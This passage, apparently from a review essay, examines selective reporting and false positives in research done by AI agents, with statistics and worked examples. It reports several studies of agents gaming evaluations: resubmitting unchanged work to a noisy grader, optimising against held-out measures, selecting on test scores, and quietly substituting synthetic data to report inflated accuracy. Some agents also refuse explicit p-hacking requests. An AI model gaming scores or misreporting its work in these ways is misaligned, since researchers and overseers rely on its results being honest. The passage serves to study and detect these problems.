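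The difference between a threefold and a thirtyfold ratio matters in practice. In the opening example, nine of ten agents got null results on an anti-flattery method. If each null result had a 20% chance of becoming public, as in TESS, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the nine did, giving an attentive reader some warning. With thirtyfold selection, each null result's chance would be nearer 2%, and the chance of any warning would fall to 17%. The 87% and 17% figures assume that the agents' reports are independent. The threefold ratio is the only one of these estimates based on a known list of completed studies, so it is the most trustworthy for research like TESS. It is a weaker guide to cheap experiments that no funder tracks.

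### How two AI systems choose what to report

Most experiments by AI agents are inexpensive and untracked. None of the studies below counts the null results that agents obtain but leave out, so they provide no figure to compare with the 20% for TESS. Counting them would require a record of every run, which most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed did not come with. There is better evidence on the narrower question of how an automated system picks the result it will report.

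Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can go from a research task to a finished paper without human help. In each system, a reward function evaluates candidate experiments and picks the one to develop or write up. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether this function relies on test scores.

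Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and then use the test set once to measure how well the chosen version does on new data. If they instead try many versions on the test set and report the best score, that score is too high for the same reason that the tenth agent's success was misleading.

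Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle so that it could not have been in any model's training data. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the sequence is accepted or rejected. They had the systems carry out full research projects on the puzzle and log every trial. From each project, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.

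They then copied each set of five and reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. They ran the system's reward function on the original and altered sets ten times for each of 20 projects and recorded which candidate it selected. A reward function that ignored test scores would select the same candidates from both sets.

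| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

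Both systems changed their choices, The AI Scientist v2 much more than the other. In about half of the altered trials, it picked the candidate that was worst on everything except the test score. It had never picked that candidate from the original sets.

The experiment shows that the systems select on test results. It doesn't show how much this inflates the scores in their papers, because in an ordinary run the three scores mostly agree. The inflation depends heavily on the size of the test set. If five candidates all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, reporting the highest of their five test scores would overstate the accuracy by about half a percentage point with the 10,000 test items used here, and by nearly 5 points with only 100. The overstatement grows as a system tries more candidates.

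Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems deliberately report only the measure that makes their results look better, and did not find that they do. They gave the systems two equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours, and corrupted some test labels so that results would look worse on one measure than on the other. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported that measure alone in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less flattering of the two. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, and in many other runs substituted a measure of its own. These choices are arbitrary and can hide a null result, but they don't consistently hide unfavourable results.

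In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so that a method could expect at most about 80% or 70% accuracy on the test set. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with synthetic data. The finished papers sometimes did not mention the change, which left readers with no sign that the system had skipped the intended test.

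Luo and colleagues tested whether a careful reviewer could catch these problems by having a language model audit 200 projects for each of four faults, half of them with the fault and half without. They planted examples of faults that seldom or never arose naturally. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting of the best test results, adding the logs and code raised accuracy from 53.5% to 70% and the share of real cases caught from 32% to 67%.

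Logs and code therefore contain information that the paper leaves out, but an audit of this quality can't establish whether a given paper is sound. Even with the full record, the auditor wrongly flagged 27% of the projects that had not selected their results. If 10% of submitted papers had this fault, only about 22% of the auditor's flags would be correct (its PPV).

The results also come from only two systems, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an old model by 2026 standards. Stronger agents may select results less often, or in ways that are harder to see in a log. How they analyse data also depends heavily on how people prompt them.

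### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In a report of August 2026, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a system they built that keeps a record of every method, whatever its score, which is the kind of record missing elsewhere. Each agent has to file a write-up before it trains anything, so all 1,601 methods have one. The number of methods for a single fault in the target model ranged from 44 for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success) to 221 for sycophancy.

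The evaluator measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closes on three to five benchmarks. It combines these results with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve on even one benchmark gets zero overall. It also rejects any method that clearly reduces the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The headline result comes from the best remaining method, which closed 82% of the gap for deception and 26% for sycophancy.

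Choosing the best of so many attempts inflates these scores somewhat. If 150 methods were equally good and the typical chance error in a score were 3 points (a figure assumed for illustration), the highest score would be about 8 points too high. An error of that size couldn't produce the result for deception, but it could easily decide which of several similar methods comes first.

The held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, is a better guide to whether the methods work at all. For each of the ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in a thousand times. The number of failed attempts behind each winner doesn't weaken this check, because the held-out scores played no part in picking the leaderboard winners. They were used only later,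 to choose a method for the audit and for larger models.

The comparison with human researchers counts the humans' failures but not the agents'. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' average includes only the best method from each run, while the human average includes every proposal. The agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which the humans had no chance to test and revise.

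Chen and colleagues chart the failures beside the successes and give prominent space to a null result of their own. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well on average as thirty in which the agent chose its own direction. The researchers infer that current agents may not need such guidance, and they are right to be tentative, since similar averages don't rule out a modest benefit.

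Outsiders can still learn little about why a method failed from a point on a chart, and the attempts are less varied than their number suggests. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Readers can learn a lot about that technique from two hundred disappointing scores for its variations, but almost nothing about the alternatives.

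In the run without the shared forum, the agents closed 17% of the gap for sycophancy, compared with 23% in the run with it. Knowing about one another's failures might have saved the agents effort, but they also shared working code on the forum, and there was only one run of each kind.

Some agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor, with a second review of everything it flagged, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%), and 26 of those were reruns of this kind. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal their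 intentions in their reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

### Arcadia Impact's case studies

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has watched agents try repeatedly for a lucky result in the same way, but much more persistently. In each of its runs, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. Every submission gets a score on a held-out measure and a place on a shared leaderboard. Partway through, the team copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what it is trying to achieve. A second model then rates how well the answer and the agent's behaviour match what the researchers wanted.

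In one case study, agents had to teach a model a set of invented concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, and that another had started optimising directly against the held-out measure. A third had decided that this measure was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row.

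Another task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread among AI safety researchers. A language model graded the drafts. The agents soon worked out that its grades were noisy and began resubmitting the same text until it got a high one. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. A repeat with a different model had much the same result. One agent that restarted with a fresh memory went back to collecting data, but when it lost first place on the leaderboard, it returned to trying to raise its score. The team acknowledges that asking for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this behaviour.

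Runs like these make it harder to measure how often agents report null results. The log contains about 150 attempts, nearly all of which failed to beat the best score, but they are repeated gradings of one text, not tests of different ideas. Counting each as a null result would greatly overstate how much the agents had investigated. But a reader who saw only the winning grade would not know that it was the luckiest of many.

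The remaining case study was the most successful. The agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, that would survive further training. They reached the maximum leaderboard score almost at once, so they devised harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. Agents in a second run did the same. But as the work went on, their descriptions became so compressed and idiosyncratic that the team had trouble telling what the agents were doing. Other researchers would struggle to learn anything from a null result described in that language, even though it had been recorded.

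## Choosing among many analyses of the same data

Null results can go unreported even when every experiment is listed, because researchers can analyse one experiment in many ways. Suppose an agent trains a model once with the anti-flattery method and collects its answers to 2,000 prompts. The agent must then decide whether to drop the prompts that the model refused to answer, which of two definitions of flattery to use, whether to compare average scores or the share of answers above a cut-off, and whether to include factual questions or only questions of opinion. These four choices, with two options each, allow 16 different analyses.

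If one of the 16 analyses shows a significant benefit and the agent reports only that one, there is no missing study to look for, because the experiment was written up. The 15 null analyses exist only in the agent's log, if it kept one.

Research that uses language models gives researchers additional choices. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that when a model generates or labels the data, a researcher can tune the prompts, the output format or the decoding parameters (such as how randomly the model picks its words) until the desired result appears. In a flattery experiment, both the model under test and the model that grades its answers have such settings.

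### The chance of a false positive among k analyses

The calculation for the ten agents also applies to multiple analyses of one dataset. If there is no effect and each of k independent analyses has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 64% for 20 analyses and 92% for 50.

Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, describes a search of this kind. He gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent ran all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). This would be reasonable evidence if it came from a single planned test, but it was selected from many. A dataset with ten variables, for instance, has 45 pairs, and 45 independent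 tests on pure noise have about a 58% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. The agent mentioned the search in its answer, so a reader who knows the number of variables can adjust for the number of tests.

The formula overstates the risk when the analyses resemble one another, as analyses of one dataset usually do. Dropping a few refused prompts barely changes the average, so if the first analysis is null, the second probably will be too. Twenty identical analyses have the same 5% chance of a false positive as one. The table shows some cases in between. (These are calculations for an invented case with 20 two-sided tests, normally distributed errors and the same correlation between every pair.)

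| Correlation between any two of the 20 analyses | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 6.4 |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 20 |

The last column matters because researchers often defend a finding by showing that similar analyses agree with it. At a correlation of 0.9, false positives are much rarer, but each one comes with about five others on average. An agent could present those five as robustness checks for an effect that doesn't exist.

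Ordinary flexibility in analysis can produce many false positives even when the analyses overlap. The 61% false positive rate in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues is about what 18 independent tests would produce. In the laboratory that tested 1,000 training methods, a false positive rate of 42% would let about 377 of the 900 useless methods pass. Even if the extra analyses helped the laboratory detect all 100 working methods, the PPV would fall from 64% to about 21%.

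### When the researcher runs only one analysis

Gelman and Loken warn that letting the data influence the choice of analysis is a problem even when a researcher runs only one, so counting analyses doesn't always reveal it. A p-value is a probability over datasets that the researcher might have obtained but didn't. Calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with those other datasets, and the usual calculation assumes the same test would have been run on all of them. If the choice of test depended on the data, that assumption is false and the p-value is wrong.

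Suppose an agent is studying a method that has no effect on flattery. It plots the results for 1,000 factual prompts and 1,000 opinion prompts, notices that the difference is larger for opinion prompts, and tests only those. It might have a good reason, since flattery seems more likely when there is no right answer. The agent logs one test at the 5% threshold. But if chance had produced a larger difference for factual prompts, the agent would have tested those instead, perhaps on the grounds that flattery is easier to measure when there is a right answer. It therefore gets a false positive whenever the larger of the two differences is significant. If the two groups have independent errors, this happens 9.75% of the time, the same rate as if the agent had run both tests and reported the more significant one. With ten categories of prompt, the rate would be 40%.

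Gelman and Loken wrote the result of such an analysis as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ is the choices about how to analyse them. The problem is that the choices depend on the data, as the second y shows. In a fishing expedition, by contrast, the researcher computes T for many choices and picks the best.

To avoid this, an agent has to state its analysis in advance as well as its hypothesis. It could write down "the method reduces flattery" before the experiment, and all 16 analyses above would still test some version of that hypothesis. But the p-value is still valid if the agent makes its choices without looking at the outcome, for example if it had always planned to drop refused prompts, or if it defined flattery before seeing any scores.

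The argument doesn't show that any particular finding is false, and it is hard to quantify for human research because nobody, including the psychologist, can say with confidence what a psychologist would have done with different data. This is easier to find out for an AI agent, because someone can start the same agent afresh on shuffled data and observe what it does. One correction for hidden attempts is based on this method.

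### Prompts that change the conclusion

When several teams of people analyse the same data, they often disagree. In a 2018 project, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the same data and two other datasets. One came from a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the other from a long-running survey of American voters, which the agents used to test a claim about television news and political views. For each question, Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity to estimate, so that agents couldn't disagree merely because they had measured different things. The agents chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to use. Each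 reported an estimate and whether it supported the hypothesis.

The experimenters used four language models and five versions of the prompt. One version was neutral, a sceptical one described the hypothesis as probably false, and an enthusiastic one described it as true. In the other two, the experimenters called the exercise a "red-team stress test" and told the agent to search for support by trying many transformations, subgroups and statistical models, then to present the most supportive defensible analysis as the main result. In the stronger of these two, they also told the agent not to mention the exercise in its report. Both versions still prohibited fabricating data.

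The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest search prompt than under the sceptical one in every dataset. The gap ranged from 34 percentage points for television news to 66 for the programming trial. Switching from the sceptical prompt to the enthusiastic one made only a modest difference. Agents that expected a result mostly analysed the data much as the others did. The large shift came when the prompt told them to look for one.

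A separate agent audited all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303. It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under the two search prompts, compared with 21% to 23% under the others, often for searching through specifications or overstating the conclusion. The audit narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. The auditor could see the whole transcript, including code and intermediate results, which readers of a paper usually cannot. Even so, it passed 43% of the runs in which the prompt had told the agent to maximise the evidence and hide that it had done so.

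Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written specification of one human team from the soccer project. The agents could depart from it where they saw good reason, but their estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the choices the team had left unstated evidently made little difference. A detailed specification can therefore remove much of an analyst's freedom, although the test covered only one team's analysis.

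### How a stated belief affects the search

The modest effect of the enthusiastic prompt suggests that beliefs alone do little harm when the search is relatively short. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that beliefs did more harm when agents had to do a much longer search.

The study used four questions on which human researchers have disagreed: how immigration affects attitudes to welfare, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria is linked to body weight. Each agent received one of two opposing personas, short descriptions of a scientist with a strong view on the question. Each persona ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and no agent was told to p-hack or to reach a particular result.

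Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each. It could review all its earlier results before choosing the next ten models. After the tenth round, it picked one of the 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, or 160 in total. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Agents with opposing personas reported different effects on all four questions. On immigration, the two groups' estimates differed by 0.020 on average, or a 2-percentage-point difference in the change in welfare support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same data. But the agents' z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical significance) differed by 5.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

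Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The opposing agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, two-fifths of the gap in the real data. This remaining gap can only have come from how the agents chose and reported their analyses.

The system had logged every model, so Miao and colleagues could see where the bias entered. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results. The gap between their average results grew over the next nine rounds as they explored different kinds of analysis. It grew again when each agent picked its final model, because agents tended to pick a result that fitted their persona better than their last-round average did. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

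Exploration can become biased without obvious misconduct. In the logs, two agents ran a simple regression and found that more immigration went with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration persona took this as a consistent finding. The agent with the pro-immigration persona suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. That concern is reasonable, but an agent that looks for flaws only in unwelcome results will end up with a lopsided set of analyses.

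The choice of immigration measure made the largest difference. Analyses that used the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative results, while those that used recent net arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents were more likely to use net arrivals and less likely to use the share born abroad. A classifier given only the analytical choices behind one random positive estimate and one random negative estimate would identify the positive one about 92% of the time.

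The treatment involved slightly more than a stated belief. The immigration personas included an instruction to trust one's own judgment about which findings were credible and important, and agents were told to recall their perspective before every round. The instructions also required every agent to try many analyses and keep one. Most users wouldn't set up an analysis that way, but someone who repeatedly asks an agent for "another look" at a disappointing result may come close.

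### Opposite conclusions that pass review

An AI reviewer built on a different model checked each final analysis for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. The reviewer received the research question, a description of the data and a summary of the analysis, which is roughly what a published paper would provide. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), with no significant difference between opposing personas. Miao and colleagues based all their results above on the analyses that passed.

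People with doctoral-level statistical training also judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. Of these, 31 (78%) were passed by a majority of their reviewers.

These pass rates don't show that the analyses were sound. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, and the AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70% of the 40 analyses. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22). The AI reviewer's pass rate on those 40 may have differed from 86%, and Miao and colleagues' preferred measure of agreement is more favourable. Still, the reviews are better evidence that selected analyses pass review than that they deserve to.

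Stricter reviewers might not have solved the problem. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from whether something other than the evidence shapes the conclusion. A reviewer who sees one finished analysis can check the analyst's ability to some extent, but would need to know about the other 99 models to check whether something else shaped the conclusion. The auditor in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues could reject so many of the runs that had searched for support because it had full transcripts.

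### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose that researchers report how unusual their result is among the results that other defensible analyses of the same data would give. A p-value describes what would happen if one repeated the same analysis on new data. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, describes what would happen if one repeated the study on the same data with a different analysis. For a reported result t:

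m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or lower) and (share of analyses with a result of t or higher)

The doubling is there for the same reason as in a two-sided p-value: a result can be unusually high or unusually low. Suppose there are 1,000 defensible analyses of the flattery data, and 10 of them show a benefit of 4 points or more. A report of a 4-point benefit then has an m-value of 0.02, while a report near the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1. If researchers picked their analyses at random from the full set, m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% of reports would fall below 0.05.

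A finding with a low p-value and a high m-value is statistically significant and typical of what other analyses show. If both values are low, the finding depends on an unusual choice of analysis.

Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes a neutral persona and others with opposing views, and agents with each persona analyse the data independently. The system logs every model they fit, not just the ones they choose to report. A reviewer removes the analyses with major errors, and the rest become the comparison set. On the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 remained after quality checks and review. The set cost about $100, and researchers can use it to judge any number of reports on that question.

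The middle 95% of z-statistics in the comparison set run from −5.3 to 2.9, so careful analysts could report either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect-size estimates cover a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who relies on one paper's confidence interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

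Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses that 42 human teams had reported on the same data. If these had been random draws from the comparison set, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the statistically significant human analyses, the share was 40%. The benchmark for that figure is 16.7%, the share among the agents' own significant analyses, because significant results tend to be extreme anyway.

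Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. The excess could also arise because people and agents analyse data differently. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The m-values are also based on z-statistics, which are too large when an analyst underestimates the standard error. An AI reviewer had checked and corrected the agents' standard errors, but not the human teams'. Some human results may therefore look extreme because their standard errors were too small.

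An m-value depends on which agents, personas and prompts produced the comparison set. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and built a second set with a different agent and model to test it. The two sets agreed 93% of the time on whether a human analysis had an m-value below 0.05. This is reassuring about the choice of agent, although two language models may share the same biases.

A low m-value also doesn't mean a result is wrong. If most analysts overlook a serious source of bias and one corrects for it, the best analysis will look like an outlier. A bug in the script that scores flattery would affect every analysis of those scores, so a false result could have an m-value near 1. The m-value measures only how much a conclusion depends on choices within the set of analyses that reviewers accept.

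### Agents that resist

Agents behaved better in other experiments. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) reports 640 sessions in which two coding agents, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, reanalysed the data from four published papers with null results. When the researchers explicitly asked for significant results, both agents refused and called the request misconduct.

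Agents do not always refuse. Reviewing this work together with that of Bertran and colleagues, Miao and colleagues report that suitable explicit prompts could still get agents to inflate their estimates, while hinting at the desired direction had only modest effects. An agent can refuse a request to p-hack only if it recognises the request as misconduct, and the search prompts that Bertran and colleagues used presented much the same request as a legitimate test of the range of results the data could support.

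*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) returned to the immigration question with newer versions of the same two products. Each agent did 20 complete runs under each prompt, with no limit on how many models it could fit. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run and Codex, OpenAI's agent, fitted about 18. The human teams averaged about 16.

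One version of the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This description had no detectable effect on either agent's average estimate. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex, but these changes could be due to chance. The agents chose somewhat different statistical models, but not the ones that people with anti-immigration views had used to shift their estimates.

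Another version of the prompt told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under the neutral prompt. Its estimates hardly changed, though. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Codex supported the hypothesis in only 5 of 20 runs, compared with 3 under the neutral prompt.

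Claude Code changed its verdict mostly by omitting the rule for deciding whether the results supported the hypothesis. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant, and 10 of its conclusions referred back to such a rule. With the instruction to select supportive results, 8 plans contained a rule and only 2 conclusions referred to one. When a plan contained no rule, the agent could treat a mixed set of estimates as support. In a few runs, it openly loosened the standard. In one of these, it declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant.

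This kind of selective reporting doesn't require the agent to hide any analysis. A paper can report every estimate, most of them null, and still mislead someone who reads only the summary. This is easier to catch than hidden analyses, because a reader can apply the original rule to the reported estimates and see that they don't meet it. Human researchers do something similar. In the original project with 73 teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

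### Why the experiments disagree

The results are easier to reconcile if one looks at what each prompt asked for and what the agents had to produce.

| Experiment | What the prompt added | What the agents had to do | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | A belief for or against the hypothesis | Estimate one specified quantity | Support for the hypothesis changed modestly |
| Bertran and colleagues | An instruction to search for support | Estimate one specified quantity | Support was 34 to 66 points higher than with the sceptical prompt |
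| Miao and colleagues | A belief, with a reminder before each round | Fit 100 models and report one | Reported estimates moved towards the belief |
| Asher and colleagues | An explicit request for significant results | Reanalyse papers with null results | Both agents refused |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A belief | Fit any number of models and give a verdict | No detectable change |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | An instruction to select supportive results | Fit any number of models and give a verdict | Claude Code's support rose from 10% to 90%, Codex's from 15% to 25% |

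The sharpest conflict is between Miao and colleagues, who found that a belief shifted estimates on the immigration question, and Alizadeh and colleagues, who found that it didn't. The results probably differ partly because the two teams measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced in a run, which would hide a bias in picking one of them, while Miao and colleagues recorded the single estimate each agent put forward. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in Miao and colleagues' experiment the averages within each round had also moved apart before the agents made their final choice.

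The length and structure of the search probably matter too. The agents in that experiment had ten rounds to react to earlier results and were reminded of their beliefs in each one. Their biases were barely visible in the first round. An agent that reads about a belief once and then follows its own plan has fewer opportunities to shift its analysis toward that belief. Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity in their experiments, which may also have limited the effect of belief, although Miao and colleagues still found similar gaps when they fixed the quantity in advance.

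Differences between models can't be ruled out. Alizadeh and colleagues used more recent models than the others, and their two agents responded very differently to the same instruction. No single experiment has yet varied the model, the prompt and the length of the search separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

Even a well-behaved agent doesn't fully protect readers, because the person using it can choose which runs to report. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of runs. Someone who wanted that conclusion could run the agent ten times with no improper instruction and have about a 65% chance of getting at least one supportive report (1 − 0.9¹⁰, assuming independent runs). If they published only that report, its log would show an honest analysis, and readers wouldn't know about the other nine runs.

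## What changes when experiments become cheap and numerous

Someone who can run an agent ten times and publish only the favourable report can run it a hundred times if the price drops. But more experiments do not by themselves make the literature less reliable, because the formula for the PPV has no term for the number of experiments. If reliability falls as throughput rises, something else must have changed too.

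### Ten times as many tests

Take again the laboratory that tests 1,000 training methods, of which 100 work. It gets 80 true positive findings and 45 false ones, for a PPV of 64%. Suppose AI agents now let it test 10,000 methods with the same prior, power and false positive rate. It gets 800 true findings and 450 false ones, and the PPV is still 64%. (All figures for this laboratory are illustrations under assumed values, not measurements.)

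A randomly chosen finding is as likely to be true as before, and the laboratory has found 720 more working methods. But if other researchers have time to repeat only 50 experiments, they can check only 4% of the 1,250 findings, compared with 40% of the original 125. The number of false findings that nobody has checked rises from 27 to 432.

Fifty repeats confirm about 26 working methods in either case, so readers who rely only on confirmed findings are no worse off, but those who use every published method will adopt ten times as many useless ones.

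### Weaker ideas and hidden repeats

The PPV falls if the extra tests go to worse ideas. A researcher with time for only a few experiments tests the most promising ideas, while one with cheap agents can keep going down the list. Suppose only 100 of the laboratory's next 9,000 methods work, bringing the total to 200 out of 10,000, a prior of 2%. The laboratory now gets 160 true findings and 490 false ones, for a PPV of 25%.

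The laboratory has still found twice as many working methods as before. The PPV among the original 1,000 methods remains 64%, while the PPV among the other 9,000 is about 15%. A reader who knew which methods the laboratory had considered promising before testing could judge the two groups separately, but published papers seldom include this.

The laboratory might instead use the extra tests to try the same 1,000 methods ten times each and publish only the successes. As in the earlier case of ten laboratories that hide their failures, 22% of the methods with at least one success actually work. If the ideas are also weak, the figure drops to 5%.

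| How the laboratory uses 10,000 tests | Working methods with a success | Useless methods with a success | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 methods once each, 10% prior | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 10,000 methods once each, 2% prior | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 1,000 methods ten times each, 10% prior | 100 | 361 | 22% |
| 1,000 methods ten times each, 2% prior | 20 | 393 | 5% |

Careless experiments would lower all these figures. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three frontier agents across 13 areas of computer science and found that they routinely failed to plan, run and faithfully report experiments. If automation doubled the false positive rate to 10%, the PPV in the top row would fall from 64% to 47%.

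Whether cheap experiments lead researchers to hide more failures depends partly on incentives. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model of how animals forage to study how researchers spend their time. In the model, a researcher spends a fixed time discovering how valuable a project is, then either abandons it or develops it into a paper. Development includes required work, such as making figures, and optional work, such as extra robustness checks. The researcher keeps improving the paper until another hour on it would bring less benefit than an average hour of research. Anything that speeds up research makes that average hour more valuable.

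In the model, if AI shortens the discovery phase, starting a new project takes less time, so the researcher abandons a larger share of projects and develops the rest less thoroughly. The model accounts for the value of projects, not whether their hypotheses are true. But researchers often consider null results less valuable, so they may be more likely to abandon the projects that produce them, which adds to the file drawer of unpublished results.

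If AI shortens the required work, the researcher publishes a larger share of projects, though again less thoroughly. Researchers could then write up some of the unreported null results in the TESS archive, but probably not most of them, because faster writing doesn't make researchers less likely to expect rejection.

In Duede and colleagues' model, papers become more thorough only if AI speeds up the optional checks. This may be happening, since agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks without manual intervention. The model predicts the direction of such changes but not their size, and it assumes that AI adds no errors of its own.

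### The best of many noisy scores

Machine learning papers often report the highest score from many attempts. Suppose an agent tries several versions of a method that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each measured score has a typical chance error of 2 percentage points, about what a 500-question benchmark would give. The table shows the average best score if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

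| Number of versions tried | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 73.1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 76.5% |

An agent that tries 1,000 versions can therefore report a gain of 6.5 points without having improved anything. Most of this inflation comes from the early attempts. The first ten add 3 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.5. Versions scored on the same questions also have correlated errors, so their scores differ less by chance. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the inflation by about 30%.

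Searching through many versions is still useful when some are better than others. If true accuracy also varied between versions by a typical 2 points, the best of 100 scores would be about 7 points above the average. Roughly half of that would be a real improvement and half would be luck. The agent would have found a better method but overstated the improvement, and retesting the method once on fresh questions would correct the overstatement.

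*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies the same reasoning to any output that looks convincing, such as a realistic image that an AI system reconstructs from brain activity. In its example, a genuine result from a single attempt looks convincing 90% of the time and a spurious one 2% of the time, so the genuine result is 45 times as likely to look convincing. But if the researcher picks the best of 20 independent attempts, a spurious result looks convincing about a third of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.7.

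Selection may do less harm on real benchmarks than these calculations suggest. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a project that built a new test set for a heavily reused benchmark. Accuracy dropped a lot on the new questions, but the project team attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new questions, rather than to researchers tuning their models to the old ones. This may not hold for an agent that can submit hundreds of versions in a weekend, especially if the test set is small.

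### The surge of papers on one health survey

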